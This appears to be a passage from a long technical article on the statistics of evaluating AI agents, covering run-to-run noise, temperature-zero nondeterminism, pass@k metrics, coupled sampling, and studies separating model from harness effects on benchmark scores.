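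The paper recommends at least ten seeds for tests this small. Averaging ten runs turns a standard deviation of 5 points into a standard error of 1.6. One of the paper's own comparisons used only three seeds, and the model S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one evaluation harness and 17.7% with another. That was too few seeds, because the gap is less than two standard errors, given how much the model's score varied between seeds elsewhere in the paper, and chance could explain it. These were small models from 2025, but the same arithmetic applies to any model's score on a 30-question test unless the score is close to 0 or 100%.

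Other kinds of scoring may be less noisy. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) reports low variance between runs on a benchmark of 16 coding scenarios, each run with two simulated users. Its main score averages five ratings by language-model judges with a set of formal checks. Partial credit may explain some of the stability, since a near miss on one scenario loses part of the credit for that scenario instead of all of it.

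### Why temperature zero does not give identical runs

Repeated runs differed in all six temperature-zero configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, although in theory they should match exactly. The standard deviation of the scores was higher than at the usual temperature in four configurations and unchanged in the other two. The increases are weak evidence that temperature zero makes scores less stable, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is itself uncertain by about a quarter.

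The cause is that computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. In the single-precision format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A language model adds a huge number of values for every token, and the order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server is processing together. The resulting differences in token probabilities are usually tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are almost tied.

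An agent writes thousands of tokens, so near-ties are likely to come up. If rounding changed one token in 1,000, two runs would have a 63% chance of diverging within the first 1,000 tokens.

In the experiment, runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. Setting the temperature to zero delayed the divergence but didn't prevent it. For DeepSWE with nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at temperature 1 and token 32 at temperature zero.

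A small difference between runs can decide the outcome. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. The two runs' reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, one run began planning to search for the class, while the other began planning to check the source code. The first run then searched a single file and inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the problem. The runs diverged before either had issued a command, so the environment can't have caused the difference.

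The position of the first different token is a crude measure, since two runs can word a thought differently and still do the same thing. The first difference may come long before anything that affects success. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the variation at temperature zero comes from rounding and how much from the environment, such as a command that takes longer in one run than in another. Both harnesses kept the whole conversation in the model's context, whereas many commercial harnesses summarise long conversations, which could add variation.

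Setting the temperature to zero to stabilize scores can also change what the evaluation measures. At temperature zero, DeepSWE lost 11 points with nano-agent and 15 with R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's scores barely moved. Comparing the two models there would therefore have made DeepSWE look much weaker than it is at its recommended setting. Hochlehnert and colleagues similarly found that higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable scores on the mathematics tests. They advise tuning the temperature separately for each model and accepting that more runs will be needed.

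### One success in five, or five in five

Repeated runs also show how often an agent succeeds on each task. From those counts, an evaluator can estimate pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (the chance that all k succeed). Each estimate is the share of possible sets of k runs, drawn from those available, that meet the condition. There are 252 ways to choose five runs from ten. If an agent solved a task in three of its ten runs, 21 of those sets contain no success, so the task's estimated pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Its estimated pass^5 is zero because no set contains five successes. If the agent solved the task eight times, every set contains at least one success and 56 contain only successes, so the estimates are 100% and 22%.

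DeepSWE with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5). If every task had offered the same 34.4% chance, the agent would have solved 88% of tasks at least once and only 0.5% all five times. If it had solved each task either always or never, all three figures would have been 34.4%. The actual results fall between these extremes, so the agent's chance of success varied between tasks. In a set of five attempts, it solves on average 15.5% of tasks every time, fails 47.1% every time and has mixed results on the other 37.4%.

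Devstral-2 with nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, so it solved 27.1% of tasks in some of the five attempts but not all. Extra attempts helped most when the same model ran with R2E-Gym at temperature zero, where five attempts raised its score by 24.9 points, from 35.4% to 60.3%. That was still below the 63.8% it solved on its first attempt with nano-agent, although the two harnesses also allowed different numbers of tool calls.

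A user benefits from pass@5 only if something can identify the attempt that worked. SWE-bench Verified's own tests do that, but a programmer with five candidate fixes and no such tests would need another way to find the one that works.

The choice of metric can also determine whether an improvement shows up. In one analysis by Hochlehnert and colleagues, DeepScaleR beat the model it was trained from by 9.0 points at pass@1 on AIME'24, but by only 0.6 points at pass@5 and 0.2 at pass@10. On that test, the extra training mostly made the model more reliable at problems its predecessor could already solve in a few tries. S1.1-7B's gain over its own starting model instead grew from 5.7 points at pass@1 to 13.5 at pass@10.

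For the strongest current models, a strict metric makes the most difference when it measures reliability on simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when the score required consistent success across repeated attempts and across the variants in a family.

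Much of that fall is arithmetic, because a model with a 97% chance of success on each of four independent attempts gets all four right only 89% of the time. The strict score also doesn't separate luck between attempts from variants that may be harder for a model every time. The failures were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The questions also aren't a random sample of easy questions, because the team kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from early 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries.

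Even so, the strict score separated models that a generous one could not. All 12 models that the paper plots succeeded at least once in 98.5% or more of the families, but their rates of consistent success ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

### What two systems can share

More runs reduce the effect of luck, but they cost money. An evaluator comparing two systems can sometimes get the same precision more cheaply by running both under the same random conditions, such as a shared seed. How well this works depends on which random conditions the systems share.

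Nearly every benchmark gives all systems the same questions, but this doesn't remove the luck in their answers. An evaluator who also shares environment seeds gives both systems the same simulated world, for instance the same customers in a shop or the same faults in a network. Some benchmarks have no random world but achieve something similar by fixing the starting state. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 23 real business applications and restores the same software versions, settings and stored data before every task. Once the agents start work, though, each changes the data in its own way, and their outputs are still sampled independently. Identical starting conditions also don't make up for a small number of successes. The best models completed four of the 106 tasks (3.8%), and several others completed two.

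Sharing a sampling seed is less dependable for language models than sharing questions or environment seeds. The best evidence of what shared seeds can do comes from a different kind of system, where one seed controls almost everything.

### Twenty-two shared seeds in a simulated economy

Sharma used a simulator in which a government and 100 households learn by reinforcement learning. The government learns to set taxes, and in one version it can also pay every household a universal basic income. To test how this option affects inequality and output, Sharma ran both versions on the same 22 seeds, for three government goals.

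The two versions' results for economic output and wealth inequality were strongly correlated across seeds, with coefficients from 0.68 to 0.99. If both versions vary equally, the covariance formula implies that comparing them on shared seeds is as precise as using about three times as many separate seeds when the correlation is 0.68, and about 100 times as many when it is 0.99.

The next table shows the estimated effects of the basic income when the government's goal combined output with equality. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything).

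| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth Gini | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Income Gini | −0.022 | −0.044 to −0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| Output per person (100,000s) | −0.9 | −3.1 to 1.3 | −23.1 to 21.2 |
| Tax as a share of output | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |

The intervals for three of the four effects exclude zero in the paired analysis, one of them barely, and none do when the runs are treated as independent. Across all three goals, four of 12 intervals exclude zero in the paired analysis and none in the independent one. Both columns of intervals use the same 44 runs, so the point estimates are identical. The intervals differ only because the paired analysis accounts for the shared seeds.

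Sharma suggests that the correlations are so high because the seed determines which of a few broad tax regimes the government settles into, and the basic income then changes the details. Some measurements support this. For a given seed, average output with and without the basic income typically differed by less than 15% of the variation between seeds. For wealth inequality the figure was 50 to 70%, so the seed had less influence on it.

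This result comes from one simulator and one policy change, and the two systems were much more alike than two language models from different companies are.

### Giving two language models the same luck

A sampling seed starts a stream of random numbers, but the same random number can pick different tokens in different models. One common sampling method puts the possible tokens in a fixed order along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a stretch as long as its probability, and picks the token whose stretch contains the random number. Suppose the possible tokens are "First", "Let" and "We", in that order. Model A gives them probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, and model B gives them 30%, 40% and 30%. The random number 0.2 makes A write "Let" and B write "First", even though "Let" is the most likely token for both.

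Other differences weaken the link further. Models often divide text into tokens differently, so their token lists don't correspond. If one model takes an extra token to say the same thing, the same random number then applies to a different point in the sentence. For agents, the files and command outputs soon differ as well.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* builds a tighter link by attaching the random numbers to tokens. At each position, every token t in the vocabulary receives its own noise value Uₜ, and a model with token probabilities pₜ writes the token with the largest value of

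log pₜ + Uₜ.

If the noise follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, each token scores highest with exactly its intended probability. Both models use the same noise values, so a token that gets a large boost in one also gets it in the other, and two identical models would write identical text. The default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, works this way, so if two models share a vocabulary and run in the same software, setting the same seed can be enough to give them the same noise.

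The researchers tested six models from Meta's open Llama family, three of different sizes and three compressed copies of the largest. On computer-science questions from MMLU, estimating the gap between the two smallest models' scores to within about 3.4 points took 40% fewer samples with coupling. For models that were more alike, the reduction reached 75%. Results were similar on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and on the HumanEval coding problems. When two models were very different, the correlation between their scores was close to zero and coupling did not reduce the number of samples needed.

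MMLU is convenient for demonstrating coupling, but the method is more useful for longer answers. When an answer is a single token, anyone who can run the sampler can usually read the model's probability of the correct answer directly, without sampling. Longer answers have too many possible outputs to list, so this shortcut isn't available. The most natural application is for a developer to compare two versions of one model, since they share a vocabulary and tend to behave alike. For models with different vocabularies, the paper suggests converting both to work character by character, but the conversion needs approximations that could change how the models perform.

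Coupling can change rankings when evaluators compare answers in pairs and count wins, though it does not change the average difference between two models on a benchmark. Suppose two models each give either a good or a bad response to a prompt, and the stronger model gives the good one 50% of the time and the weaker model 40%. If they sample independently, the stronger model wins 0.5 × 0.6, or 30% of the time, and loses 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. With coupling, the stronger model gives the good response whenever the weaker one does, so it wins 10% of the time and never loses. The margin is 10 points in both cases, but coupling turns many wins and losses into ties.

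With three models and two prompts, coupling can change how the models rank. In the paper's example, the models give the preferred response with probabilities 0.40, 0.48 and 0.50 on one prompt and 1.00, 0.90 and 0.89 on the other. Under independent sampling, the third model has the highest average win rate, at 16.2%, and the first has the lowest, at 15.5%. Under coupling, the first model has the highest, at 5.3%, followed by the third at 3.0% and the second at 2.3%.

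The paper takes such reversals as a sign that a model's apparent advantage may come from the randomness of its outputs. In this example, however, the scoring method contributes at least as much to the reversal, because a win rate gives no credit for ties. If a tie counted as half a win, the first model would rank first under both kinds of sampling, since the margin between wins and losses is the same in each.

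In an experiment with real outputs, coupling had a milder effect, breaking a tie but not reversing any order. The researchers had GPT-4o judge the six Llama models' answers to 500 questions from Chatbot Arena users, with ten seeds for each. Under independent sampling, the largest model and its lightly compressed copy were statistically tied for first place, with average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. Under coupling, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original was alone in first place.

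### The limit of five seeds

Sharing seeds can make each pair of runs more informative, but having only a handful of pairs still limits what a test can show. The sign-flip test illustrates this. It assumes that the two systems are equally good, so each difference between them was as likely to be positive as negative. The analyst computes the average difference for every possible combination of signs and counts how many of these averages are at least as extreme as the observed one.

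Five pairs have 2⁵, or 32, possible combinations of signs. Even if one system wins on all five seeds, the opposite combination, in which the other system wins all five, is equally extreme. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold however large the differences are. The minimum falls to 0.031 with six pairs and 0.002 with ten. With three seeds, the number that Hochlehnert and colleagues used on the larger mathematics tests, it is 0.25.

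A t-test can produce a smaller p-value from five pairs, but it assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, and five differences are too few to check that. A one-sided test can reach 0.031, but the analyst must have predicted which system would win before seeing the results.

Machine learning experiments often use only five seeds. In *Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration*, Qureshi (2026) used five trained models to compare methods for carrying a model's memory over to an updated version. Qureshi tested each method on 320 events but averaged the results within each model and treated the five models as the independent units. One method had a lower average error than another but was better in only three of the five models, which is as close to an even split as five seeds allow.

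The limit applies when the seed is the unit of comparison, as when one seed fixes a whole simulated world or training run. It does not apply when two agents each attempt the same 500 coding problems five times, because the analyst can average each agent's five attempts at a problem and still have 500 paired differences to test.

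## Experiments that change the agent harness

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in advanced science, needs almost no harness. The evaluator sends the model a question with four possible answers and records the letter it picks. Even so, Epoch AI found that four public evaluation libraries used four different prompts, only some of which ask the model to think step by step, and that their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1.

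Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with several prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That gap is 12 of the test's 198 questions, and chance could explain it. A single score near 77% on a test of this size has a standard error of 3 points, and Epoch AI saw similar variation when it repeated the test without changing anything. The prompt may still have a small effect, but 198 questions are too few to detect it.

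Agent harnesses differ in much more than wording, and changing them can move scores more than changing the wording does. Epoch AI found that switching harnesses changed Kimi K2 Thinking's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points and GPT-5's by up to 11. Two runs of the same agent on that benchmark typically differ by about 2 points, so chance can't explain gaps that large.

### How a grid separates the model from the harness

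To compare the influence of models and harnesses, researchers run every model under every harness. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the score of model m under harness h in run r as

score = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕᵣ.

Here μ is the average score over the whole grid. The model effect αₘ is the model's average over all harnesses minus μ, and the harness effect βₕ is the harness's average over all models minus μ. The interaction γₘₕ is the pair's average score minus the sum of μ, αₘ and βₕ, so it is positive when a harness suits one model unusually well. The last term is run noise. If every pair has the same number of runs, the squared effects add up to the total variation, so each source has a definite share of it.

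Zhang and colleagues use two simpler measures. Harness variance is the variance of one model's scores across harnesses, averaged over the models. Model variance is the variance of the models' scores under one harness, averaged over the harnesses. Wang and colleagues prove that the interaction adds the same amount to both:

harness variance = Var(β) + Var(γ)

model variance = Var(α) + Var(γ).

Harness variance is therefore larger whenever the harnesses' averages differ more than the models' averages do.

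### Three similar models under three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues tested GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using three harnesses they wrote. They ran each model-harness pair twice, with a limit of 50 steps. The minimal harness kept the whole history in the context, described every tool at length and never retried a failed tool call. The improved harness summarized old steps, retrieved the relevant ones, offered fewer tools, explained errors in a fixed format and retried failed calls. The full harness also had the model check its work after each step, checked for repeated actions and could return to a saved earlier state. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

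| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

GPT-5.4 averages 0.9 points above the grid's average of 58.1, and the full harness averages 5.1 above it. Adding both differences to 58.1 gives 64.1, but GPT-5.4 scored 63.5 under the full harness, so the interaction for that pair is −0.6.

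In this grid, harness variance is 18.48 and model variance is 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, for long tasks and models of similar strength, the harness often matters at least as much as the model. Both variances include 1.81 from the interaction between harness and model. Without it, the harness effects account for 16.67 and the model effects for 0.56.

Noise could explain much of the small variance between models. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which corresponds to 3.4 points on 100 tasks, or 2.4 points for the average of two such runs. With that much noise, three equally good models would show a variance of about 3.8 on average, more than the 2.37 in the grid.

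However, the two runs in the grid agree far more closely than this, differing by at most 1 point in each of the nine cells. If each run had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, nine matches that close would occur only a few times in a million. The noise estimated from these repeat runs adds only about 0.1 to the model variance. Either these agents were unusually consistent or the two runs were less independent than the paper describes.

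Even if scores were perfectly repeatable, they would still depend on which 100 tasks happened to be in the sample. By Wang's rule of thumb, the difference between two scores near 58% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points. Models using the same harness differ by at most 5 points, so the data don't establish which model is better. The average gain of 10 points from the minimal to the full harness is more certain.

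The paper also counts ranking reversals, where two models swap places between two harnesses. It finds six in nine comparisons and treats them as evidence of interaction between model and harness. But six is the most possible with three models and three harnesses. For any two models, either the same one leads under all three harnesses, which gives no reversals, or their order under one harness differs from their order under the other two, which gives two reversals. Three pairs of models can therefore give at most six. If the models were equally good and chance set their order under each harness, the expected number would be 4.5, and six would occur 47% of the time.

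The choice of models and harnesses affects the ratio of harness variance to model variance even more than noise does. Zhang and colleagues picked these models because their scores on a public coding leaderboard were within 0.8 points of each other, which almost guarantees a small model variance. They also made one harness deliberately bare, and leaving it out lowers the ratio from 7.8 to 3.3. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 20 points lower under every harness, harness variance would be unchanged, model variance would be about 104 and the ratio would be 0.18. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that 7.8 holds generally, and they limit their argument to models of comparable strength.

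### Eight models of very different strength

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion from a much larger experiment. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each. The models ranged from GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model ran under both Terminus-2 and its developer's own harness (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI).

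A mixed-effects regression with a separate baseline for each benchmark estimated the effect of each model and harness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effects spanned 0.451 across models and 0.087 across harnesses, a ratio of 5.2. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the harness and that a good harness can't replace a capable model.

The ratios 7.8 and 5.2 are on different scales because one compares variances and the other compares ranges. Ranges are also easy to calculate for Zhang and colleagues' grid, and they show where the studies differ.

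| Experiment | Range of model effects | Range of harness effects |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.8 points | 10.0 points |
| Shi and colleagues | 45.1 points | 8.7 points |

The two experiments found harness effects of similar size. They led to different conclusions about whether the harness or the model matters more because one compared three models of nearly equal strength and the other compared a developer's smallest models with its largest.

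Some features of the Harbor experiment may make harnesses look less important than they are. Codex ran only with GPT models and Claude Code only with Claude models, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a model moves to another developer's harness. The harness effects are also averages over 54 benchmarks, so a harness that gains 10 points on coding and loses 10 on web research could have an average effect of zero. Eight effects also tend to span a wider range than four, even when both sets vary equally.

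### Seven harnesses and ten models

More recent experiments cover the range between these extremes. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 274 office, data and software tasks under seven harnesses, with one run per combination. The harnesses were Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Hermes, Goose and Nanobot. Each finished component of a task earned partial credit.

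| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5 (Nanobot) | 73.1 (OpenClaw) | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64.2 (Nanobot) | 69.6 (Goose) | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5 (Nanobot) | 69.5 (Claude Code) | 5.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 61.8 (Nanobot) | 70.3 (OpenCode) | 8.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.8 (Codex) | 69.9 (Goose) | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.3 (OpenClaw) | 69.5 (Codex) | 5.2 |
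| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.9 (Nanobot) | 68.3 (Codex) | 7.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 (Claude Code) | 69.5 (OpenCode) | 9.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.2 (Nanobot) | 59.6 (Hermes) | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9 (Goose) | 65.1 (OpenCode) | 39.2 |

No harness is best for every model, and six of the seven are best for at least one. The best harness may therefore depend on the model, but the smaller gaps between harnesses could be due to chance. If these scores were as noisy as SWE-bench Verified scores, after adjusting for the smaller number of tasks, the best and worst of seven equally good harnesses would typically differ by about 5.5 points. Partial credit probably reduces the noise somewhat. Chance is unlikely to explain why Nanobot came last with six of the ten models, and it cannot explain Qwen3.8-27B's 39-point gap.

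Yao and colleagues also tested whether matching harnesses to models improves scores. They chose the best harness for each model on some of the tasks and tested those choices on the rest. Compared with using one good harness for all the models, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points. Most of the "best" harnesses in the table therefore rank first partly by luck, or lead by too little to matter. However, matching raised the share of tasks with full credit by about 2.6 points.

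### Why the ratio varies so much

Wang and colleagues ran five open models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, with three runs per combination, which let them estimate noise separately. The table shows each source's share of the variation in scores.

| Kind of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Finding facts in long patient histories | 47% | 25% | 14% | 13% |
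| Clinical data workflows | 36% | 10% | 14% | 40% |
| Hospital administration in a browser | 73% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Average | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

The harness and the interaction together account for about a quarter of the variation. Some of that is also noise, because averaging three runs doesn't remove all the luck. In a grid of this size, noise adds about a third of its own share to the interaction, or roughly 6 of the interaction's 12 points. For the data workflows, where the agents rarely succeeded, noise could account for nearly all of the apparent interaction.

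The ratio of harness variance to model variance depends on which models are included. For the patient histories, it is 0.64 with all five models and 1.45 with only the three that the paper features. For the clinical calculations, narrowing the sample to the same three models raises the ratio from 0.18 to 0.82.

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that tasks matter too. It paired five models with four harnesses on three benchmarks of command-line and professional work. The next table compares the experiments. The ratios for Harness-Bench and *Finding the Right Fit* are calculated from the published average scores.

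| Experiment and selection | Models | Harnesses | Harness variance ÷ model variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all harnesses | 3 | 3 | 7.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, without the minimal harness | 3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, patient histories, featured models | 3 | 5 | 1.45 |
| Wang and colleagues, patient histories, all models | 5 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Yao and colleagues, without Gemma and Qwen | 8 | 7 | 0.96 |
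| Yao and colleagues, without Qwen | 9 | 7 | 0.32 |
| Yao and colleagues, all models | 10 | 7 | 0.55 |
| Li and colleagues, TUA-Bench | 5 | 4 | 0.96 |
| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.12 |

Removing Qwen from Harness-Bench lowers the ratio, because Qwen is the model most affected by its harness. Removing Gemma as well triples it, because the remaining eight models are much closer in ability. In *Finding the Right Fit*, the ratio for the same models and harnesses is 0.96 on TUA-Bench, where the models' scores are close together, and 0.12 on Terminal-Bench 4, where their averages range from 7% to 54%.

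No single ratio can therefore show whether the model or the harness matters more. Choosing between the newest models of two leading companies is like the comparison in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the harness can easily matter more than the model. Choosing between a large model and a small, cheap one is more like the Harbor experiment. For either decision, the harness effect in points is more useful than the ratio.

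### Whether stronger models depend less on the harness

The harness might matter less for a strong model, which can work around a missing tool or recover from a confusing error. Epoch AI reports that harnesses have the largest effect on weaker models. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores also varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Without Qwen, the correlation across the remaining nine models is −0.67, just short of statistical significance.

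Part of that correlation comes from the way it is calculated, because one very bad harness both lowers a model's average and increases its variation. Ranking the models by their best score avoids this problem but creates a bias in the opposite direction, because a model whose scores vary more is more likely to have one very high score. The correlation then weakens to about −0.5, or −0.3 without Qwen.

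Li and colleagues' results, which include newer and stronger models, don't fit the pattern. The table shows the gap in points between each model's best and worst results across the four harnesses that all five models used.

| Model | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.3 | 9.4 | 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.4 | 5.6 | 11.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 17.5 |
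| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10.7 | 10.3 | 6.3 |

On TUA-Bench, the two strongest models' scores vary least across harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5's score varies most, although its average is the second highest. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score varies least there, but only because it solved at most six tasks, so its score had little room to fall.

The ranking of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra depended on the harness. Of the 63 tasks in the Terminal-Bench 4 comparison, Claude solved 36 and GPT solved 31 with the OpenHands harness. With PI, a much simpler harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. GPT also led with the other two harnesses, 33 to 22 and 34 to 26.

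The scores count only one run per task, so Claude's five-task lead with OpenHands could be luck. If runs vary as much as they do on SWE-bench Verified, the difference between two scores on 63 tasks would have a standard error of about 6 points, and Claude's lead is 8 points. The evidence that the harness changes the gap between the models is much stronger than the evidence that it reverses their ranking. The gap moved by 38 points between OpenHands and PI, about 4.5 times the standard error of that change.

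*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had similar results. It tested four models with each of four harnesses, running each task four times, on benchmarks that included 45 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On those tasks, scores varied most across harnesses for the two models with the best results. MiniMax M3 solved 62.8% with OpenCode but only 30.6% with Codex, and Kimi K2.7 ranged from 10.6% to 48.9%. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview ranged only from 31.1% to 36.1%, and Qwen3.6 from 15.0% to 26.7%.

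DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview was less steady on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts, and its scores ranged from 20.7% to 50.7% across harnesses. All four models did best on this benchmark with Codex. MiniMax M3 scored 87.0% with Codex but only 12.7% with Pi CLI, a version of the PI harness.

These results don't support a general rule about whether the harness affects weak or strong models more. A weak model's score may drop a lot when a harness requires something the model can't do, as Qwen's did with Goose, but its score on hard tasks has less room to fall. A strong model can still have a habit that lowers its score in one harness.

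### What goes wrong between a model and a harness

Changing one component at a time gives the clearest evidence about causes. Wang and colleagues built a simple harness, MH-Lab, to do this. They stopped the harness from summarizing old history, removed the tool and reminders for keeping a plan, or hid the tools behind a search function so that the model had to find each one before calling it. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points, for Qwen3.6 and GPT-OSS-120B.

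| Change | Model | Calculations | Patient histories | Data workflows | Browser tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summaries | Qwen3.6 | +1 | −12 | −4 | −39 |
| No summaries | GPT-OSS-120B | −1 | +6 | +2 | −17 |
| No plan | Qwen3.6 | −2 | −4 | +1 | 0 |
| No plan | GPT-OSS-120B | −2 | −1 | +2 | −18 |
| Hidden tools | Qwen3.6 | 0 | −14 | +1 | 0 |
| Hidden tools | GPT-OSS-120B | −4 | −6 | −4 | −15 |

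Summaries mattered most on the browser tasks, which take many steps. Without them, the history outgrew the context in 67 of Qwen3.6's 72 attempts. Wang and colleagues had limited the context to about 65,000 tokens to cause this overflow. At the models' normal context lengths, the commercial and open-source harnesses summarized in only 2 to 5% of attempts, so summaries can explain little of the difference between those harnesses.

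The plan helped GPT-OSS-120B but not Qwen3.6. Without it, GPT-OSS-120B gave up much sooner on the browser tasks, taking a median of 63 turns instead of 176.5, while Qwen3.6's browser score didn't change. GPT-OSS-120B's figures are rough because there are only 24 browser tasks and the effects on it varied considerably between runs.

When the tools were hidden, both models tended to find a tool and then call it by name, which the harness rejected. Qwen3.6 made this mistake in 95 of 96 attempts at the calculations. It recovered and reached the same score, but used three times as many tokens. The same problem appeared in Hermes, a released product. When Wang and colleagues turned off its tool search, Qwen3.6's score on 12 browser tasks rose from 17% to 50%.

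A similar mismatch partly explains Qwen3.8-27B's sharp drop in score with Goose in Harness-Bench. Goose has no tool for reading a text file and expects the model to use the command line. In the attempts that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen called nonexistent tools 69 times with Goose, nearly always to read a file, and never did so with OpenCode. Other models used the command line. But these calls affected only 33 of 261 tasks, too few to account for a 39-point drop. The logs also include attempts in which Qwen worked out what to do but never wrote the required files, even after it had found another way to read its inputs.

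*Finding the Right Fit* traces several failures to what happens after an error. PI sets no time limit on commands by default. In one task, Kimi K3 started an image editor in a way that left it waiting for input. With PI, the command never returned and the attempt ended at the 40-minute deadline. With openJiuwen, another of the four harnesses, the same mistake produced a timeout message after 300 seconds, and Kimi then found the cause and finished the task. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on more than half of its commands in PI, which helps explain why it did well with such a simple harness.

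OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action. This safeguard ended 55 attempts, only one of which scored above zero. In 48 of the 55, Kimi K3 had repeatedly sent an edit command without the text to insert. Attempts stopped for this error made up about a sixth of Kimi's 282 attempts with OpenHands across the three benchmarks. Kimi avoided the error with openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

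These explanations come from reading logs, so they are less certain than MH-Lab's results. Li and colleagues examined a few matched attempts in detail, and there were other causes too. For example, in 25 of Kimi's 62 PI attempts on Terminal-Bench 4, the connection to the model's provider broke during a response, and the attempt counted as a failure.

Harnesses often change scores by changing how often the agent delivers an answer at all. Wang and colleagues found that, for nine of ten combinations of model and task type, harnesses differed more in how often the agent answered than in how well it scored on the questions it had answered under every harness. In *When Agents Fail*, MiniMax M3 with Codex scored 36 out of 100 overall on one benchmark of office skills because only a little over a third of its attempts ended properly with a usable result. Those attempts averaged about 95.

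However, attempts that end normally can still score poorly. On ClawMark, a set of multi-day office tasks, all of Kimi K2.7's attempts with Codex ended normally, but their average score was 12 out of 100. With OpenCode, 88% ended normally and the average was 70. *When Agents Fail* checked whether Kimi was announcing actions in its reasoning and then not taking them. This happened in 6.8% of attempts with Codex and 40.5% with Pi CLI, where the average score was also 12. But the affected attempts scored only about a point lower than the rest, so this can't be the main cause of the low scores.

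Adding a verification step helps only if the check uses good evidence. In the grid of GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, the full harness's checks caught failed edits and broken tests before the agent submitted its work. Zhang and colleagues credit these checks with most of the full harness's gain over the improved harness. OpenJiuwen's reminder to recheck every requirement was less useful. It appeared in 54 of Kimi K3's 63 attempts on Terminal-Bench 4 but did not decide the result in any of the matched cases that Li and colleagues read. In one, Kimi had to design a game console whose video output matched a reference image. It compared its output with the wrong frame of its own simulation and reported a perfect match. After the reminder, it repeated the faulty comparison.

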